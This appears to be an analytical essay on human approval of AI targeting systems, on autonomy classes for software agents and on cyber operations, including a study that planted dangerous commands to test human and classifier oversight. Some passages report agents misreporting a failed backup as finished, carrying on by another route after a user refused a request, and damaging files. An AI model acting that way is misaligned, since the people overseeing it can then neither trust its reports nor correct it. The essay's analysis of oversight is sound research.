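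US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026). An automatic check for old imagery could well have saved the school, but it also gives the approver another automated system to trust. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

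### The arithmetic of approval

The average time available for each case follows from two numbers:

seconds per case = 3,600 × approvers on duty ÷ recommendations per hour

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. With one approver on duty around the clock, that would have left about 86 seconds for each target. With ten, it would have left about 14 minutes. The real figures would be lower, since approvers also spend time on targets they refuse.

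The number of approvers is not public, and planners had probably prepared many of these targets before the war, so the pace alone doesn't show that approval was nominal. But Maven does need far fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that in exercises and operations before 2026, a US Army corps used 20 staff to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Much of the work saved is routine, but the smaller staff also leaves out people who might have noticed that a building had become a school.

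Suppose a command post receives 240 recommendations an hour and has three approvers, which leaves 45 seconds for each recommendation. If a proper check takes six minutes, the post needs 24 approvers. Then an update doubles the software's output and the post adds no staff, so the time falls to 22.5 seconds. The system's classification under the cycle criterion stays the same, because a person still has to press the approval button.

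A legal minimum decision time would limit this only if it were long enough. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. At five seconds each, the three approvers could clear 2,160 recommendations an hour. Participants in the aircraft experiment had more time than that to compare three features with a guide. ARI has fast engagements in mind, where even a few seconds may prevent a disaster, but a five-second minimum would be almost useless for planned strikes on buildings.

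### Why a low refusal rate proves little

A low refusal rate is not enough to show that approval is nominal, because even a careful approver would accept 99% of an excellent system's recommendations.

The table compares two hypothetical command posts. The first has software that is wrong in 1% of cases and an approver who catches every error. The second has software that is wrong in 10% of cases and an approver who catches one error in ten. For simplicity, neither approver refuses a correct recommendation.

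| | Good system, careful approver | Poor system, inattentive approver |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors among them | 10 | 100 |
| Refusals | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that the approver lets through | 0 | 90 |
| Refusals if supervisors plant 50 known errors | 50 of 50 | about 5 of 50 |

Both posts have a refusal rate of 1%, and only the planted errors show how they differ. Airport security uses this method by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The aircraft experiment worked the same way, because the researchers knew which advice was wrong.

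A good test also needs planted correct cases, since an approver who refuses everything would catch every error. The planted cases must look like real ones, including the kind of stale but official-looking file that existed for Minab. An approver who catches all fifty planted errors could still miss about 6% of errors in the long run. Because a planted error could reach a missile crew by accident, armed forces would have to run most of these tests in exercises, where approvers are probably more alert than in the third week of a war. The result is therefore likely to be too favourable, but it is still much better evidence than a refusal rate.

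### The same problem in data protection law

European data protection law already has a version of the cycle criterion. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a bank could try to avoid it by employing a clerk to click to approve every refusal its software proposes, and the same manoeuvre is possible in weapons policy.

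Europe's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under these guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. These conditions roughly match three of the four parts of nominal approval and leave the fourth, time, implicit.

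In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A woman who was refused a loan after a lender received her score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the score had not counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not have made a decision.

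Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act also relaxed the restrictions on most solely automated decisions, so the classification now matters less.

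The British test is based on what the person contributes. Outsiders can more easily apply the SCHUFA test, which is based on how much the outcome depends on the machine, because they need only the recommendations and the results.

### What the SCHUFA reasoning would do to targeting software

The GDPR does not cover military operations, so the ruling can serve only as an analogy. Applied to targeting, it would mean that software selects a target when commanders draw strongly on its recommendation, even if a person signs the order. If officers struck nearly everything that Lavender or Maven recommended, the software would count as part of an autonomous weapon for oversight purposes.

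The gap that worried the Court exists here too. An approver who sees only a score can't explain why the software marked a person, and the developer who could explain it doesn't carry out the attack.

Like refusal rates, this test does not show whether commanders follow a system closely because it is accurate or because they are careless. Some duties should apply in either case. If a recommendation nearly always leads to a strike, the state should test the software and put it through legal review. A ban should depend on the reason, since it would make little sense to prohibit a system because people had correctly learned to trust it.

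The analogy has other weaknesses. Commanders also draw strongly on radar, so the test would have to cover only software that proposes whom or what to attack. Otherwise it would classify every good sensor as an autonomous weapon and be useless. Reliance also varies between headquarters and grows over time, so a lawyer who reviews the software before its first use can only estimate it from exercises. Finally, a commander might argue that they are not responsible for a decision the software made. The Court's ruling does not support this argument, because it placed duties on the company that produced the score and did not treat the software as responsible.

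### Definition or rules on use

The natural reply is that the definition should stay simple and classify weapons by design, leaving rules on use to govern the quality of approval. On this view, a weapon's design determines whether it requires human approval, but whether the person approving makes a real decision depends on the shift, the workload and the person. It would make little sense for a weapon's legal class to change because its operator was tired.

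Rules to reduce automation bias exist in outline. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, a non-binding text that nearly 60 states had endorsed by October 2024, asks states to train personnel to reduce this bias. Kahn and colleagues quote the UN expert group's draft of May 2025, which called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, welcome the group's turn away from "meaningful human control", a phrase they think implies managing machines too closely.

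The reply is right about the definition, but it works only if the rules on use cover more systems than the definition does. The UN group's measures apply only to lethal autonomous weapons, so the rule against automation bias does not cover a decision-support system in which human approval is a formality. Such a system probably needs that rule more than a ship's gun does. The US directive partly avoids this problem because it also requires appropriate human judgement for semi-autonomous weapons. But it regulates weapon systems, and DiNapoli finds a gap in the regulation of AI that develops targets before any weapon is involved.

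It is probably better to keep the cycle criterion for weapons and add a separate duty for any software that recommends targets to a person. States could accept this duty without agreeing that such software is autonomous. It could require a minimum time per case for each type of target, access to the underlying intelligence and its date, a right to refuse without penalty, and regular tests with planted errors.

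### Records that prove a human decision

Rules on approval need evidence that someone followed them. Gubrud and Altmann designed such evidence for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no hidden autonomous mode, so they proposed to verify each attack afterwards:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands, with codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
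2. A "glass box", a device with a published design, computes a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the order. A hash is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit of the record.
3. A second glass box on the weapon stores the time of the shot, which must come after the order.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack. The state keeps the records.
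5. If there is a well-founded suspicion about an attack, the state hands over that record and the inspectors check it against the hash.

The system would show that an order came from a particular console before the weapon fired, but Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove which person gave the order. A sealed record also can't show what that person was thinking. It is good evidence of how much time and information an approver had, such as four seconds and a coloured box. An army could use the same records to calculate its own average approval times without a treaty.

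They also require the commander to have enough information to judge the target "without relying on machine assessment", target recognition or preprocessed data, and otherwise to hold fire. Read literally, this would rule out Maven and probably most modern radar displays, which show no raw data. A weaker version would require the approver to see the original imagery and the date it was taken. A sealed record of the Minab strike's approval would then show whether the warning about old intelligence was on the screen at the time.

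## Applying the criterion to software agents

The cycle criterion applies to a software agent, which has no radar or warhead, only if the agent has equivalents for sensing, deciding and acting. An agent that repairs a web shop senses by reading files, error logs, web pages and the output of earlier tool calls (the model's requests to use a tool). It decides when the model chooses the next step. It acts when a tool call changes something, for instance by editing a file, restarting a server or sending an email.

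This translation works for most calls, but reading can also be an action. An agent fetches a web page by sending a request to someone else's computer. If the address contains a customer's password, the agent leaks the password just by reading the page. Looking up a patient's medical record changes nothing in the database, yet Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists it among the riskier uses of agents, with an average risk score of 4.4 out of 10. For software, it therefore makes sense to count a call as an action if it changes something or passes information to someone who didn't have it.

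Software agents pose another difficulty because the text they write becomes their later input. An agent might note in a file that a backup has finished when it failed, then read the note fifty calls later and delete the original data. A Harpy drone can misread a radar signal, but it doesn't produce the signals it will later detect. The cycle criterion still applies, because it requires only a path from input to action without a person. But a person who approves the deletion may be relying on the agent's mistaken note, so the approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

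### Calls, tasks and consequential actions

The result also depends on what one counts. In a hypothetical example, a company tells an agent to fix a fault that makes its web shop charge some customers twice. The agent makes 200 tool calls, three of which require a person's approval under its permission setting.

- 150 calls read files, logs and test results.
- 42 calls edit or test a private copy of the code, which engineers can easily restore.
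- 5 calls have wider effects and need no approval. The agent installs a package from the internet, deletes old logs, changes a database setting, cancels a batch of pending payments and describes the fault on a public forum.
- 3 calls have wider effects and need approval. The agent puts the new code into the live shop, restarts the payment server and emails the affected customers.

| Unit counted | Result | Class |
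|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 197 of 200 run without a person | 98.5% autonomous |
| Whole task | The agent cannot finish without three approvals | Semi-autonomous |
| Consequential action | 5 of 8 run without a person | Autonomous for five actions, semi-autonomous for three |

Counting calls exaggerates the agent's independence because most calls only read files. The figure can also change for trivial reasons. If the agent read every file in two halves, it would make 350 calls, and 99.1% of them would run without a person, but nothing in the shop would be different.

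Counting whole tasks has the opposite fault. A company could get any agent classed as semi-autonomous by requiring approval for something trivial, such as the title of its final report. It could also choose where a task begins and ends. METR, a nonprofit that measures how hard a task AI models can complete, has a sensible rule for this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It defines a task as a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. This would stop a company from bundling a year of unrelated jobs into one task with a single approval, but not from adding a token approval to each job.

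Counting only consequential actions is closest to weapons policy, which ignores a missile's steering corrections and counts only the critical functions. It also gives the most useful answer, because an inspector would see that the agent needs approval to restart a server, which is easy to undo, but can cancel payments without it.

The drawback is that someone has to list the consequential actions beforehand. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible, which would be one or two in a 200-call task, so the list might be short. But the estimate is based on individual calls, and calls that are harmless alone can do damage together. For example, copying a customer list to a temporary folder and making a folder public are both routine, but doing both with the same folder exposes the list.

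A single tool call can also hide many actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and in 31 of them a user had approved a command that didn't show its effects. A request to run a setup script looks ordinary, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains. The criterion should therefore apply to effects, even though the approval prompt usually shows only the command.

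### Permission settings

The class of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, depends heavily on its permission setting. By default, it used to wait for the user to approve each action, which made it semi-autonomous. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent is then human-supervised if the user is watching and fully autonomous if not. A third setting skips all permission checks.

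Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode from 14 August 2026. The default class changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous although the model and its tools stayed the same, and users can change it back with one key combination. The criterion therefore classifies a deployment, meaning a model with particular tools, permissions and surroundings, with or without a person at the screen. Anthropic also describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, not a fixed property of a model.

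Paragraph 25 classifies a weapon by what it can do. Under the same rule, every copy of Claude Code would be autonomous, even if its user checks every command, because it could run without those checks. The rule therefore can't direct oversight towards the agents that nobody is watching. A rule based on an agent's settings could do so, but a user could quickly get round it by changing them.

As with weapons, the better choice depends on the duty. A developer should test a model with approvals switched off, because some users will run it that way. Limits on unattended work make more sense for a deployment, especially if an administrator has locked the approval setting.

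In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose that an outside body test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with given tools in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate when the tools or environment changed. This suits a bank that runs one agent for years better than a programmer who connects a new tool every week, although the proposal includes a faster procedure for minor updates.

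### Two scales for agents

The levels in that proposal describe the user's role. Feng and colleagues keep the model, the tools and the request the same at every level to show that autonomy is a design choice. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at level 5 the agent delivers a finished report.

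| Level | User's role | What the user does | Class under the cycle criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Semi-autonomous |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | Autonomous for the agent's share, unless it waits for approval |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent | Depends on whether the agent waits for the feedback |
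| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and approves consequential actions | Semi-autonomous for those actions, autonomous for the rest |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only shut the agent down | Autonomous |

Level 5 still has an emergency switch, so in weapons terms it is human-supervised if a person has enough time to use the switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

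Feng and colleagues see a weakness in treating level 4 as safer than level 5, because an agent that can earn money by itself after one simple approval poses about the same risk as one that needs no approval. They also ask how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

The method for measuring the level is less convincing. Evaluators first run the agent without a user. If it fails, they add approvals, then feedback, then closer collaboration, until it reaches a set success rate. The more help it needs, the lower its level. An agent that stops because its designers told it to wait for approval would get a lower level, as it should. But an agent that is bad at the task would also get a lower level, even if its owner lets it run unattended. The method can't distinguish these two cases, although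 the weak agent running unattended is probably more worrying.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale based on how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between two paths, then chooses a tool and its inputs, then decides whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

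This scale and the cycle criterion can give opposite results. A model that only sorts emails into "keep" and "delete" is on the second step of the scale, but it is autonomous under the criterion if the program deletes emails without anyone's approval. A coding agent that writes and runs new code is at or near the top of the scale, but it is semi-autonomous if a programmer approves every command. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but this claim is hard to assess without first choosing a scale.

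Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. Errors compound over many steps, and a third party can hijack an agent to steal confidential data. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code could also override human control, so they recommend building only semi-autonomous systems. Feng and colleagues agree that the risks of level 5 may usually outweigh the benefits, but they would allow it in a sealed environment, or where a user's involvement demonstrably makes the result worse.

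Comparing different jobs can't test the argument against full autonomy, which is about what happens when the same agent does the same job with less human control. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks of whether a computer system is working scored 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The more autonomous job probably scored lower for risk because people give agents freedom where little can go wrong.

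### What users do with approval

People grant Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience with it. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

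Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues that governments should not require approval of every action. That is plausible, but the rise from 5% to 9% is weak evidence of supervision because experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with danger. The data also doesn't show how often users failed to interrupt when they should have.

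The same study estimated that 73% of tool calls through Anthropic's general programming interface had a person in the loop in some way. This is an upper limit, because Claude made the estimates and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The estimate was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. None of these figures measures the share of agents that are autonomous, because they count sessions, turns or tool calls, not agents.

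The August announcement has better evidence on whether users review what they approve. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so that rate shows little about how carefully they reviewed them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). Both let it through in 110 cases. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

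The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so real users may do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It reports a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who chose manual approval may work differently from those who chose auto mode.

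The cycle criterion counts manual approval as semi-autonomous and would exempt it from the duties for autonomous systems. Yet if the test is even roughly right, manual approval stops far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode. This doesn't justify exempting auto mode too, because once nobody approves the calls, safety depends on a classifier that missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands. There is good reason to require independent tests of that classifier.

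Fatigue probably explains much of the poor human result. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described refusing several requests, only for the agent to carry on by another route. A refusal normally ends a weapon's attack, but to stop an agent it would have to cover the goal as well as the command.

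One remedy is for the user to approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show the user a bare command on a single line, while a plan gives much more information. People seem to read plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. But the user approves a plan before the agent acts, which raises the same problem as choosing a target before launch. "Email these forty customers" names the individual targets, like a missile fired at one tank, while "Email the affected customers" names only a category and leaves the agent to decide who belongs in it. The approval can also become outdated. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context.

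### Autonomy is not ability

News reports often illustrate the growing autonomy of AI with METR's time horizon, which measures something else. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time *t*:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b ln *t*))

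The numbers *a* and *b* describe the agent. Its 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half, so ln *t* = *a*/*b*. A model with a horizon of 27 hours, for example, should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. METR's original plot showed the horizon of the best models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

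METR explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't measure what an agent is permitted to do without approval. A model with a 27-hour horizon is semi-autonomous if a person must approve each command, while a ten-line script that deletes old files every night is autonomous despite having hardly any ability.

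People also grant less autonomy than the models could use. When Anthropic published its figures in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the time horizon is measured in human working time and the turn length in the agent's running time.

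Ability still matters for oversight, because a more capable agent can do more damage when nobody is watching. But the time horizon would make a poor legal threshold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon also leaves out most work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. An agent that can finish a day's programming may still be bad at recognising when to stop and ask.

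### When several agents share one cycle

The cycle criterion applies to a single system that senses, decides and acts, but developers often divide this work among several agents. In the web shop, one agent could read the error logs and write a summary, another could choose a repair, and a third could carry it out. An inspector who examined each agent separately would find none of them autonomous, because none completes the cycle alone. Together, though, they would change the live shop without a person taking any of the steps.

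The remedy is to classify the combination, as paragraph 25 does with components "operating together". One can trace a consequential action back through every program that led to it until one reaches a person. The combination is autonomous for that action if the person only started the process, and semi-autonomous if the person had to approve the action itself.

This raises the problem of which linked agents to count as one system. An agent might publish a web page that another company's agent reads a week later before placing an order. If every such link counted, most of the internet would be one system. A narrower rule would include an agent only if its output starts or directs another agent's work. That rule would cover the three repair agents and exclude the agent that published the web page, but it would also miss two trading programs that react only to each other's prices.

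The operator is also unclear when one agent starts another. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI". That definition is practical for engineers, but it would undermine a rule about human control. A coordinating agent could start five others and approve all their requests. Each of the five would look semi-autonomous because it would wait for its user's approval before acting, even though no person was involved. A legal version of the criterion should count only approvals by people, just as the US directive defines a weapon's operator as a person.

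Even then, several people may qualify. Suppose a factory's purchasing agent orders parts from a supplier's sales agent, which starts a third agent to book a lorry. The factory manager who made the first request can't see the supplier's permission settings, and the supplier's engineer who chose those settings doesn't know about the order. But only the engineer could have required approval for the booking, and he or she decided not to. It therefore seems most sensible to place the duties on whoever sets the permissions of the agent that finally acts, and to treat that agent as autonomous if no person could have stopped the booking.

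Tracing such a chain requires records that often don't exist. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's software into one session, so the work of three cooperating agents may look like three unrelated streams of calls. An inspector could follow the chain more easily if each agent passed on an identifier for the original request and logged every human approval under it.

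## Agents that attack and defend computer networks

An army can disable an enemy radar with a missile, or it can break into the radar's computers and switch it off. The second method is the closest that software agents come to using a weapon. Weapons-style oversight would apply to a program that does this only if the program is both a weapon and autonomous. It makes sense to ask first whether it is a weapon, because that question rules out most hacking software.

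### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Much of the law that protects civilians, including the duty to verify targets, applies only to attacks in this sense. Spying and propaganda can help win a war without being attacks.

A program does nothing violent in itself, so lawyers look at its effects. They usually start from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which independent legal experts wrote at the invitation of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Estonia. Under Rule 92 of the manual, a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The experts disagreed about what damage means for a computer. Suppose a program gets into the computers of an army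 supply depot:

- It copies the stock lists and leaves. This is espionage, not an attack.
- It ruins the hardware, and technicians have to replace parts. Most of the experts called this damage.
- It disables the computers until technicians reinstall the operating system. The experts were split.
- It deletes the stock lists, but the computers keep working. Most of the experts did not regard data as an object, so for them the deletion alone damaged nothing.

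Governments also disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks. France declared in 2019 that an operation is an attack if the targeted equipment stops providing its service, even temporarily. An Israeli government lawyer argued in 2020 that an operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage. The ICRC's position is closer to France's, because under the narrower definition an army could shut down civilian services without observing the rules on attacks.

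Rule 92 applies in the same way whether a person or a program carries out the operation. The NATO centre dealt with autonomy separately in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2019), where Rain Liivoja, Maarja Naagel and Ann Väljataga define it as the ability to perform a task without real-time interaction with a human operator. Their definition is very close to the cycle criterion, but they write about "capabilities", a broader term than "weapons" that also includes defensive and spying software.

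### Software under paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 of the UN text describes a combination of weapons and technological components, so a program can fall under it as a weapon or as a component. The paragraph doesn't define "weapon", but the Tallinn Manual classes software as a cyber weapon if it is used, designed or intended to cause the kind of harm that makes an operation an attack.

This brings back the question of purpose, which the Chair of the UN talks had ruled out as a test of whether a system meets the definition. Ignoring purpose makes little difference for missiles, which have few peaceful uses, but it is often the only difference between a software weapon and a software tool. An agent that tests a bank's defences with the bank's consent needs the same skills as one that robs the bank. A definition based on skill alone would classify every good coding agent as a weapon.

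The words "loss of life" exclude most of the remaining programs. An agent that copies files or freezes a ministry's computers ordinarily can't kill anyone, though one that can switch off hospital ventilators might. The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems also contained a bracketed phrase that tied the description to the scope of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That convention applies in armed conflict, but states do much of their hacking in peacetime.

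The ICRC called paragraph 25 the foundation for all the provisions that follow it in the draft, so none of the testing, limits on use or human judgement in those provisions would apply to a program that falls outside the paragraph.

An agent can also count as a component of an autonomous weapon. Suppose an agent switches off an air-defence radar just before a swarm of armed drones arrives and picks its own targets. The two are "operating together" in the everyday sense, but the agent is probably not part of the weapon because it takes no part in identifying, selecting or engaging the drones' targets. If it also read the enemy's vehicle-tracking data and told the drones which lorries carried ammunition, it would be part of the weapon. Tan, writing in Just Security, expects more cases like this because autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms rather than in a single weapon.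 The company Scale AI already promotes "agentic warfare", in which agents plan and carry out multi-step actions. Tan finds it unclear where these agents would fall in the Pentagon's classes.

### The cyber exclusion in Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons explicitly excludes cyber software. The 2023 version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". DefenseScoop (2023) highlighted this exclusion when the revision appeared, but the original directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), also excluded autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". The newer wording is slightly broader because it no longer specifies what the software is for.

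The directive covers non-kinetic as well as kinetic force, so without the exclusion it would probably apply to some cyber weapons. It treats hacking as a danger to weapons. Testers must check that a weapon can withstand hacking, and the definition of a failure includes enemy cyber attacks and spoofing.

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyber capabilities at all. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis that the Washington research organisation CSIS published before the directive was revised, lists cyber weapons among those exempt from senior review. That exemption is narrower, because a ship's gun that is exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements, such as testing and legal review.

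Other rules fill part of the gap. The US Air Force has required legal reviews of cyber capabilities since 2011. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, separate from the update of Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also requires the AI that security agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning someone can monitor what it does and take corrective action. An agent that breaks into a foreign network without anyone approving its steps could still meet this requirement if someone can monitor and correct it.

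The practical case for the exclusion is that review could take too long. Two rounds of approval by three senior officials suit a missile that takes years to develop, but a cyber weapon may depend on a flaw that the enemy could repair next week. A faster review would address this problem without leaving the software out. The case for exclusion also gets weaker as agents improve, because an agent that can find new flaws by itself stays useful much longer than a program built around one flaw.

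### Worms

The cycle criterion can classify a program whether or not it is a weapon. The table shows how the criterion applies to four cases and how the law of armed conflict would probably treat the same effects in a war.

| Case | Would it be an attack in war? | Class under the cycle criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, a worm (2003) | Disputed, since it interrupted services but broke nothing | Fully autonomous |
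| Stuxnet (discovered in 2010) | Yes, it damaged machinery | Fully autonomous in spreading and striking, but people had chosen the target |
| Software that isolates infected computers | No | Human-supervised if an analyst is on duty, otherwise fully autonomous |
| Espionage campaign (2025) | No, it took data | Semi-autonomous at a few decisions, autonomous between them |

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without help. Slammer was only 376 bytes long. In its first minute the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds. If that rate had continued, one infected computer would have become 75,000, roughly the number it eventually reached, in

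8.5 × log₂(75,000) ≈ 138 seconds.

The Slammer worm reached 90% of the vulnerable computers in about ten minutes, slowed by congestion from its own traffic. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic put cash machines out of service. Nobody could have intervened at that speed, and the worm had no built-in way to be stopped, so it belongs in the fully autonomous class.

Worms also support the argument that errors repeat at machine speed when no person is involved. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that first checked whether a computer already had a copy. Because administrators might fake the answer, the worm installed itself anyway one time in seven. This was so often that computers filled up with copies and slowed to a halt, and Morris had no way to stop the worm. A rule requiring extra testing for programs that act without a human step would have fitted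 this case well.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the program had to work without a live operator. It spread among ordinary Windows computers and looked for industrial controllers of a certain make, connected to equipment arranged as it was at Natanz. When it found a match, it altered the speed of the centrifuges while control-room staff saw normal readings. It probably ruined around a thousand centrifuges.

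Stuxnet resembles a Harpy drone, which also carries a target profile and acts on a match. But a Harpy's profile describes a type of radar, of which there may be dozens, while Stuxnet's was so detailed that it described one plant. Its makers had therefore chosen the individual target before they released it, so under the second sentence of sub-paragraph 25(a) it would fall outside the UN definition, like a missile fired at one tank. Brazil's objection to that sentence is unusually strong here, because Stuxnet took months to reach its target.

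The words "loss of life" in the definition might also mean that Stuxnet does not count as a lethal autonomous weapon, even though it sensed, decided and acted on its own. No one is known to have died, so the answer depends on whether a bursting centrifuge could have killed a technician, for instance by releasing toxic gas.

A missile normally passes over the houses on its route without touching them, but Stuxnet infected other computers on the way to its target. Its makers had chosen the plant, while the program itself selected the computers it entered along the way. By September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, nearly all of which had nothing to do with centrifuges. It did little harm to them. NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, wrecked the computers it reached, including those of the Danish shipping company Maersk. The White House put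 the worldwide damage at 10 billion dollars. Weapons definitions cover only how a weapon identifies, selects and engages its target. For software that copies itself, a definition would also need to cover how it spreads.

The ICRC's proposal to let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature would be very strict if it applied to software. Little on a computer network is military by nature, because armed forces use commercial software, rented servers and civilian cables. These become military objectives only through their use, and a server used by armed forces may also hold a hospital's records.

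### Automatic isolation

Many organisations run security software that monitors every computer for signs of an intrusion and disconnects suspicious ones from the network. In a hospital, for example, the software might detect that a computer is encrypting thousands of files, calculate that this is probably an attack, and disconnect the computer within a second.

Requiring a human to approve disconnecting an infected computer would largely defeat the purpose of disconnecting it. If the number of infected computers doubles every 8.5 seconds, one infected computer becomes about 133 in the minute an analyst takes to approve the disconnection. Navies let ships' guns fire automatically at missiles for the same reason.

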